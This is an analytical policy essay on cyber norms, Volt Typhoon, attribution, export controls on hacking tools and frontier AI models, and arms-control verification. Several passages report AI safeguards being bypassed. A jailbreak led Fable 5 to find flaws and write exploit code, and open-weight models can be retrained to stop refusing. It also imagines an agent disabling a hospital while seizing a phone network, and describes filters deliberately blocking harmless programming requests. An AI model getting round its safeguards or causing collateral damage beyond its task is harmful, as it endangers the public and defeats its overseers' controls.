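Broad lists of critical infrastructure weaken the protection of the most important systems. A norm that covers a film studio as well as a hospital gives an attacker no more reason to spare the hospital, and it makes a breach sound less serious. Differences between countries' lists also make innocent mistakes more plausible, because the attacker may see an ordinary business where the victim sees critical infrastructure. A government could also add a sector to its list after that sector has been attacked. In 2015 the experts suggested that states voluntarily tell each other which categories they consider critical. Governments have a reason to keep the details private, since a list of individual sites would show an attacker where to strike.

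AI developers would face the same problem if they tried to train a model to stay out of critical infrastructure. They would have to choose what counts, and an agent inside an unfamiliar network may not be able to tell that a hospital depends on it. A short common list would help both diplomats and developers. In July, Pakistan proposed something close to this, asking for clear commitments that critical infrastructure, "especially healthcare, energy, and water", must stay off-limits in peace and war, according to the United Nations transcript of the plenary's fourth meeting. Germany and South Korea suggested critical infrastructure and ransomware as early topics for the thematic groups. Hospitals seem the easiest place to start, because attacking them brings a state little military benefit and few governments would defend it openly. Power grids are harder, since they often serve both homes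 and military bases.

### Volt Typhoon and access without damage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, which China denies. In 2023 Microsoft judged "with moderate confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, Lostri reported in Lawfare. American agencies went further in a joint advisory in February 2024, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They had "high confidence" that the group was placing itself on office networks so that it could disrupt the equipment behind physical services. They found it doing this in several critical sectors.

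The networks the hackers entered and the material they took suggest that they were preparing for sabotage rather than spying. Threat Beat's *Volt Typhoon's long shadow*, which summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, points out that most of the networks held little of interest to foreign intelligence. The hackers looked for network diagrams and manuals for industrial equipment. They also entered networks in Guam, whose naval port and air bases would be important to an American response to an attack on Taiwan. The access would be useful for sabotage, but this evidence cannot show that China's leaders had decided to use it.

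Even if the American account is right, Volt Typhoon probably did not break the infrastructure norm. The agencies accuse China of preparing to disrupt services, while the norm forbids operations that damage infrastructure or impair its use. An intruder who copies a manual and keeps a way back in has done neither. Violating American sovereignty would not by itself break the norm, which covers only operations that are both illegal and harmful.

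Other parts of the UN texts offer a stronger basis for complaint. The 2021 experts encouraged states to refrain from using networks in ways that can threaten international peace, and hidden access to another country's power supply arguably does that. They also suggested national rules against inserting harmful hidden functions into products, but this fits Volt Typhoon less well because breaking into a network is different from tampering with a supplier's equipment. Some governments might call the access an illegal threat of force. Estonia's legal position, in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Estonia (2021)* (2021), covers threats of cyber operations against critical infrastructure that would cause serious damage, injury or death. But a government normally makes its threats known to its opponent, and Volt Typhoon's hackers were trying to stay hidden.

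A norm strict enough to prohibit Volt Typhoon's operations would also prohibit some American ones, which gives the US the same reason to hesitate as it had over the bilateral ban in 2015. A ban on planting access for later sabotage would also be difficult to monitor, since spies and saboteurs can enter a network in the same way and leave the same software behind.

AI could reduce attackers' need to gain access in advance. If an agent can take over a company network in a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, an attacker may be able to wait for a crisis before breaking in. The victim would then lose the kind of warning that American agencies got when they discovered Volt Typhoon. Attackers who target industrial equipment still have good reason to prepare early, because they need to learn how a particular plant works, and the AISI test did not cover that.

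### Establishing who attacked

If a hospital's computers fail and the government suspects another state, investigators first look for the flaw that the attacker exploited, the malicious code, the stolen accounts and the servers that sent commands. This evidence may lead to a particular country, but attackers often rent or hijack machines abroad. The investigators therefore also compare the code and choice of targets with earlier cases, and may use intercepted messages or informants to identify the people involved.

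Attributing an operation to a state requires connecting the people who carried it out to a government. An intelligence officer on duty acts for the state, so the connection is simple. With a contractor or criminal gang, the usual legal test is whether the government instructed, directed or controlled the operation. The infrastructure norm has a lower threshold because it also covers governments that knowingly support an operation.

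Finally, the victim's government has to decide whether the operation broke international law and what to say publicly. In 2021 the UN experts advised governments to consider the technical evidence, the scale of the harm, the wider context and the results of talks with the suspected state. No UN body judges the evidence. A government that publishes everything it knows may expose its intelligence sources, but if it publishes too little, the accused state can easily dismiss the charge.

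A state is still responsible when its own officers run an AI agent, because the agent is their tool, but intention becomes harder to prove. An officer might tell an agent to take control of a region's phone network, and the agent might disable a hospital along the way. The norm forbids only intentional damage, so the government could reply that nobody intended to disable the hospital. The technical tools for AI governance that Saito and colleagues reviewed do not record how many of the decisions a person made before launching a system. Investigators could settle the question by recovering the agent's instructions, but those would probably be on the attacker's own computers.

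Investigators could once treat a very skilled intrusion as a sign of state backing because few others could afford one, but criminals' use of AI models makes that evidence weaker. By 2025 the United Nations working group had noted that some non-state groups had abilities previously available only to states, and AISI's tests have since shown how cheap such skill can be. If investigators find only a gang behind an intrusion, under the UN norms the victim should ask the gang's host country for help.

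Identifying a model that anyone can download reveals little about who used it. Finding a Chinese open-weight model in an American network, for example, is only weak evidence that the Chinese government was responsible. If the attacker uses a company's online service, as in the campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, the company may have account details and a full record of the attacker's instructions, which is more than investigators usually get. But when the company is foreign, a government would depend on its willingness to share those records, and might suspect it of protecting its own country.

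### Whether the norms restrain anyone

Supporters value the norms because they give states shared terms for making complaints. In July 2026 the EU and Britain jointly accused Russia of using private companies, activists and criminals to attack European targets, and the EU imposed sanctions on some of those involved. A week later, the EU argued at the UN and in its written statement (EEAS, *EU Statement*) that using such proxies contradicted the norms on territory and infrastructure. Portugal complained in similar terms about state-linked theft of data and technology. Neither the EU nor Portugal had to negotiate a new standard first, and Russia could not easily reject norms that its own expert had helped to write.

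Governments also use the norms to guide domestic policy. The EU has published an overview of the laws and agencies it uses to implement each norm, and the African Union is preparing guidelines for its members. For small states with few specialists, this work may be more useful than public accusations, because it can make their hospitals and power companies harder to attack even if foreign governments ignore the norms.

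The evidence that the norms restrain attackers is much weaker. In 2021 the experts found that harmful activity against critical infrastructure had become "increasingly serious", and the working group was still reporting an increase in 2025. The Red Cross told the July plenary that cyber operations in recent wars had disrupted power, transport, banking and water, and had also affected medical facilities. A state that breaks a norm faces no automatic penalty, and it keeps its veto in the forum that discusses the norms. The EU's sanctions on Russian hackers rest on European law, so the EU could have imposed them without any UN norm.

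The growth in the number of attacks does not prove that the UN norms have had no effect, since it might have grown even faster without them. To show that the norms restrain governments, researchers would need to find operations that a government planned and then dropped because of a norm, and governments keep such decisions secret. Xi accepted the 2015 promise on commercial hacking when sanctions were days away, but the UN norms have never had a comparable threat behind them.

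## Export controls on hacking tools and AI models

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Unlike the UN norms, they can be enforced, because a government can fine or prosecute a company that breaks them. Governments have tried to apply them to hacking twice, first to the tools that spyware companies sell and then, in 2026, to AI models. Both attempts hindered defenders as well as attackers.

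### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the successor to the committee that coordinated Western limits on technology for the Soviet bloc. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong, but China does not. The lists have no legal force of their own. Each member writes them into its national rules and decides which licences to grant.

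In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". Britain proposed the controls after researchers found European spyware on the devices of dissidents from countries such as Bahrain. To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract data, change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs "externally provided instructions".

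The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software would have made any traveller with an infected laptop an unlicensed exporter. In export law, "technology" includes technical knowledge that one person passes to another.

Security researchers objected that the definition covered most exploits. An exploit for a web browser defeats the browser's protections and makes it run somebody else's code, whether the author is a spy or a researcher who wants the flaw fixed. The control on technology worried them even more. A researcher in Germany who explained to an American company how to break into its product would be exporting knowledge for developing intrusion software. So would a multinational's security staff if they discussed an attack with colleagues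 in another country. Because Wassenaar exempts anything in the public domain, a researcher could publish a zero-day without a licence, where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to report it privately to the maker.

The US Commerce Department's draft version of the Wassenaar controls, published in May 2015, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a "policy of presumptive denial" for products that had or supported zero-day exploits. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. The department dropped the draft, and in 2016 the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

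In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report or fix a vulnerability, or to respond to a security incident. Both exemptions apply only if the recipient is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair. The United States' own rule took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and included broad exceptions for defensive work.

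The exemptions for vulnerability reports were workable because a report has an obvious recipient, such as the maker of the software. An exemption for AI models is much harder to write, because a customer can ask a model to find a flaw in a program for good or bad reasons and may get the same answer either way.

Wassenaar has had only modest success against the spyware companies it was aimed at. Its rules restrain exports only as much as the government issuing the licences wants them to. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company, a general licence under the new rules and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked files exposed sales to governments such as Sudan's.

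### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France tried a broader approach in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaign groups on the trade in spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. In April 2025 the talks produced a voluntary code of practice for states. About twenty governments, mostly European, supported it at first. Neither China nor Israel, which is home to several leading spyware companies, was among them.

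The code covers governments as both regulators and customers. Under it, governments should control exports, set clear legal rules and oversight for their own agencies' use of these tools, and consider a seller's conduct when they buy. Buying decisions give the code's supporters some influence over companies outside their territory, because governments are the main buyers of advanced spyware. The same method would have much less effect on AI developers, who sell mostly to businesses and the public. The code's idea of a hacking product also fits general-purpose models poorly, because their hacking skill comes with their programming skill.

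### Who was allowed to use Mythos

A company, Anthropic, imposed the first important limit on access to an AI model because of hacking risks. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to roughly 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own code for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months.

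On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they had to meet its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and Samsung were among them.

Project Glasswing had no Chinese members, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Chinese networks still benefit when a partner fixes software used worldwide, provided they install the update, but they gain nothing for software written and used only in China. Exclusion also gives Chinese companies a reason to build an equivalent, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports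 amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that several have set out to do so.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version.

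Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The reason for the order is still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic was defending its own product,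 but others could repeat this test. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account rests on a single source, and the department did not publish its letter at the time.

The legal basis was new too. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access when the letter treated such access as an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees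 in Canada sued to overturn it.

The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of these, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

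Mythos 5 remained restricted. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still described the model as restricted to approved American users. The legal order had lasted 18 days, but the practice of asking the US government first continued after it ended. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

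To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its filters to refuse many requests that were probably benign, because a wide margin makes a small jailbreak less useful. Defenders therefore bear much of the burden, as they would have under the American draft of 2015.

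### China's October draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. AsiaOne reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can threaten critical infrastructure by writing and modifying malware on their own. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement.

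The AI technologies are among 40 additions, of which 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, government or key infrastructure. These bans seem meant to protect Chinese secrets, and would do little to keep hacking tools away from foreign criminals.

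The Chinese draft counts running a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order, by contrast, covered customers who only sent requests to a model in an American data centre. The Chinese choice is easier to defend as a way to prevent attacks, because a company keeps its control over customers as long as it runs the model itself.

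Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so the rules could not restrict any model that Chinese companies have already released. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing could therefore refuse or delay a release at registration, but nothing in the coverage indicates that it tests models for hacking ability at that stage.

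### Why nobody can recall a released model

An open-weight model is a set of files, and downloaded copies keep working after the developer deletes the original. The developer cannot force anyone to install a safer version. Users can also retrain the model on a small set of examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and that the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The rule avoided a repeat of the encryption case because it did not cover open-source models, an exemption noted in Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced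 Computing and AI Models*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later.

Wassenaar, the 2025 American rule and the Chinese draft all exempt what is already public. Licensing something that everyone has would be pointless. But the exemption means that publishing a model removes it from export controls, so a government that wants to limit an open-weight model has to act before its release.

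Neither the United States nor China has been eager to restrict open models. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open, because Chinese companies want them built into systems at home and abroad, and that American policy since July 2025 has encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value". Both governments began to reconsider in the summer of 2026. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. At the same time, Woodward and Rogoyski write, the US was reportedly considering limits on Americans' use of Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The American limits might reduce the risk of relying on Chinese software, but an attacker in a third country could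 still download the models.

Model size is a practical obstacle for some attackers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, these take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Unlike a state, most criminals would have to rent or hijack servers to run the model, and a data centre operator might notice.

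### How far open models trail

AISI estimates that open models match the hacking performance of closed ones after four to seven months, but this is an average over many tasks. Tests of Kimi K3 show how much the gap depends on the task. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the tests together in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
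|---|---|---|
| Average progress on a 32-step company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete takeovers of that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Exploits that ran any code the attacker chose, for 41 flaws in a browser engine | 0 | about 20 |

On the network test, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind, in line with AISI's estimate. Kimi K3 did less well than April's Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps.

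The lag on writing exploits is harder to express in months, because the open model never achieved the most serious result. It scored 32% on the full exploit benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so for an attacker without special access, the gap between open and closed models was smaller than the table shows.

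These figures are from July. The leading closed model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a much harder network than the one Kimi K3 beat once in ten attempts. Open models have also improved. If they trail closed models by five months, their performance in December would be close to that of the closed models in the July table.

### What the delay is worth

Controls on closed models can give defenders extra time only until an open model catches up. Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted more than three months, since the open model Kimi K3 still trailed it in late July. In June, Anthropic guessed that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

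Glasswing's partners used the first two months well, if Anthropic's count of 10,000 serious flaws is right. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the reports and getting fixes written and installed. The head start therefore helps most the organisations that were already easiest to protect. A few months is plenty for a browser or cloud service that updates itself, but a power company may get one chance to install a fix in that time, or none.

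The delay also has to be renewed for each stronger model, because that model will find flaws the previous one missed and defenders will need early access to it too. The delay does not restrain a government that has its own frontier model or steals the weights. It is mainly useful against criminals and less advanced states, which would otherwise get the model at the same time as defenders.

This is still a benefit, and it would be larger if developers of open models delayed their most capable releases until users had received fixes for the flaws those models could find. Current export controls do not require this delay.

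### The complaint from allies

Allied governments learned in June that Washington could take away a tool their defenders were using. The order had no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not rely on AI that another country could withdraw from one day to the next.

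Attackers lost little, because they could still use open-weight models or abuse other commercial models through ordinary accounts. A country under attack could therefore be "denied the frontier for defence", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, while its enemies had models that were nearly as capable.

They compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States long kept the ability to deny the civilian GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier AI, so they would more likely turn to an open model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order led European and Asian customers to look for other suppliers and increased the appeal of models that no state can switch off. Since the leading open models are Chinese, an American control meant to keep hacking ability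 away from China may help Chinese developers.

Defenders of selective access can reply that every additional user is another account that an attacker could hijack or a hostile employee could misuse, so even friendly organisations have to be vetted. Foreign organisations can be vetted too, as the foreign members of Project Glasswing show. Most defensive work also does not require the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, and that weaker models can sort through logs or help decide which updates are urgent.

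It may be better to share a model's results without sharing the model. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. A foreign hospital's software supplier could use such a service with much less risk than direct access to the model would create.

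A scanning service helps more before an attack than during one. It would have been little use to Hugging Face's response team in July, which needed a model that would answer questions as the intrusion unfolded. It also leaves the United States in control of the supply, so it does not resolve Macron's complaint unless the US government promises allies not to cut them off without notice, and it has published no such promise.

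## Arms treaties with and without inspections

Export controls restrict what companies sell, but not how governments use their own weapons. States have limited those weapons mainly through arms treaties, which differ widely in how far they let members check on each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010, both between Washington and Moscow, let each side inspect the other's missile bases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, although it bans weapons that are much easier to hide than missiles.

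### Counting missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government began by declaring what it had and where. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Americans listed 31 sites and the Soviets 133, and inspectors had 90 days to visit them all and check the declarations. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

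Each side could also visit sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a total of up to 185 visits over the 13 years of inspections. The United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. Most inspections were therefore more routine, such as checking the original lists or watching crews destroy missiles.

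Inspectors had to watch missile factories constantly, because a new missile could leave at any time. Up to 30 American inspectors stayed at the assembly plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and a Soviet team watched a plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors also had to tell similar missiles apart. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside as the banned SS-20 but carried one warhead instead of three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads.

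New START was harder to check than the INF Treaty in one respect, because it set ceilings instead of banning a class of weapon. A single INF missile found after 1991 was a violation, but an extra long-range warhead broke New START only if it took a country's total above 1,550. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

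Under New START, the two sides counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry up to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear bombs on its aircraft, so inspectors would have found none to count. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties, describes the counting rules in *New START at a Glance*.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces twice a year. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant. Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations. Ten of these were at operating bases, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as their number remained obvious, so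 inspectors could check the declaration without learning much else.

By February 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They had stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty allowed them a combined 36 inspections a year, so they had used nearly their whole allowance in the nine years before they stopped.

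### How the missile treaties ended

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, but the treaty's missile ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new cruise missile (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*). Russia denied this. Because inspections had ended, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence and could not send inspectors to settle the dispute. It left the treaty in 2019.

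New START broke down in stages. When the United States asked to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, saying travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States rejected this and formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. A month later, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation.

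One Russian argument, reported in NTI's *Whither New START*, was that inspections could help Ukraine attack the bases that Americans visited. This concern had some basis, since Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022. But Russia also said it would not return to the treaty until Washington de-escalated over Ukraine, so the concern about inspections was at most part of the reason.

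New START's numerical limits remained in force after verification broke down. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia ended all data sharing and notifications under the treaty on 28 February 2023. The United States later withheld its own, but Russia still promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered Putin's offer to observe the limits for another year. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

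The US wants a broader agreement that includes China, which refused in February to join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage". At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient" and notes that negotiations on arms limits have still not begun.

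Neither treaty failed because of poor inspections. New START inspections worked for nine years, and they failed to resume after a pause only once relations had collapsed for other reasons. Well-designed checks can reassure two governments that want to keep a deal, but they do little to make either government want to keep it.

### A ban on germs without inspectors

A vaccine maker and a weapons programme can grow the same microbes in the same equipment, a problem that missile negotiators did not face. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore defines its ban by purpose rather than by listing organisms. States may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Defensive research remains legal, and the ban covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972.

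Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept such weak procedures because the treaty required it to give up little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the US had a nuclear arsenal to deter attack.

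The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western specialists disagreed for years about whether to believe them.

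The West began to understand how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Three years later Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The programme ran for well over a decade while the treaty was in force, and it took an accident and a defector to expose it.

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, received routine visits and accepted an investigation if another member accused them of a violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch violations but might expose the secrets of American drug companies and of its own defensive research. Other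 governments would not go ahead without the US, and the talks collapsed.

Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could be useful without proving compliance. A government that had to declare a plant and receive visitors there would find it harder and more expensive to make weapons in it. This is a fair point, but the American objection was also serious. Staff can clean out a fermentation tank before the inspectors arrive, leaving no evidence of what it held.

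Defensive work made the problem worse. Shortly before the talks failed, the US had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether someone else could do the same unnoticed. An inspector could hardly have told it apart from the beginnings of a weapons plant. The convention remains in force but has no inspectors.

### How much an inspection must reveal

Inspections helped make the INF Treaty possible, but they were the reason the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory that accounts for both outcomes. It starts from the puzzle that states seldom agree to limit arms, even though an arms race costs both sides money and both should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because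 a state could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked.

Inspections can also reveal military information unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how its guards work, where its radars point and which of its other weapons are in poor repair. A workable deal therefore needs checks that are good enough to deter cheating but do not reveal so much that they endanger the inspected state. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

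Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Suppose that, compared with keeping the deal, a state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. If they catch cheating with probability p, the state can expect to gain:

6 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 6 − 16p

Cheating is no longer worthwhile on average when the inspectors' chance of catching a violation, p, is above 6/16, or 37.5%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without being certain to detect it.

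Now suppose the deal is worth 3 to this state, perhaps because it saves money on weapons, and inspections good enough to pass 37.5% would leak secrets worth 5. The state would end up 2 worse off, so it would refuse even if it never meant to cheat. If a better inspection method cut the leak to 2, the state would come out 1 ahead and could sign.

Greater consequences for being caught or better satellite detection could also make the deal work. If the state lost 20 instead of 10 by being caught, inspectors would need only a 23% chance of success and could look at less. If satellites alone caught half of all violations, the state would not have to let inspectors in.

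The example treats a leak as a fixed loss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a leak is harmful because it shows the inspecting state how to attack or out-arm the other state, which tempts it to break the deal. The other state expects this, so it refuses inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which any spy in a port could see. They never managed to limit armies or air forces. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and the British navy's leaders feared that inspectors would notice how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down.

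In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections on their own soil either. The talks that began in 1985 succeeded after the United States proposed full-time access to just one factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones, so inspections would expose fewer secrets than under the earlier proposal. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

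Iraq, the most troubling case, shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating if a state keeps other secrets in the same building. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access to that service, which had been responsible for hiding the weapons. But Saddam also had reason to keep them out, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the US invaded in 2003.

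The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. Coe and Vaynman predict that states will not agree to limits when neither spying nor inspections they would tolerate can detect cheating, but in 1972 they did agree. The most likely explanation is that the United States had already given up the weapons and was asking others to do the same without giving up anything more itself. The Soviet Union then cheated, as the first condition predicts when the chance of detection is low.

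### Tools that lose their value once shown

An exploit may stop working once an inspector has seen it, whereas a missile still works after it has been counted. If one government shows another a zero-day it has been saving, the other can have the flaw fixed or use it first. Showing ten exploits also doesn't prove that a government has no others. Coe and Vaynman use warships as their example of weapons that are easy to limit without inspections, because ships are large and look different from anything civilian. Cyber weapons, which lack these features, are their example of weapons that are hard to limit this way.

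Borghard and Lonergan (2018) point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that people can write malicious code on practically any computer, so inspectors searching for undeclared tools would need access to all of a government's networks. The inspectors would then learn where those networks are weak, which no government would allow.

Spying, the usual substitute for inspection, is also riskier in this field. A satellite can photograph a missile silo from orbit, but a spy has to break into a foreign network to see inside it. The victim can't tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, gathering ordinary intelligence or preparing an attack, so an attempt to verify the treaty could set off the crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

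The difficulty of monitoring is only one of four reasons that Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute, gave for the absence of cyber arms control. Another is that governments can't measure each other's cyber strength. They can count warheads, but code can be copied without limit, and many tools work against only one target. The skill of a country's hackers would be a better measure, but it is hard to imagine a treaty capping it.

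The technology also changes too quickly and unpredictably for negotiators to judge what they would be giving up, and a cyber treaty might be out of date before it was signed. Nuclear weapons took years to develop, often in view of the other side's satellites, which left time to adjust an agreement.

The last obstacle is enforcement. A state that discovers a violation has to establish who was responsible and persuade the treaty's other members, perhaps long after the event. It then has to find a proportionate response, which is difficult if the damage was only to data.

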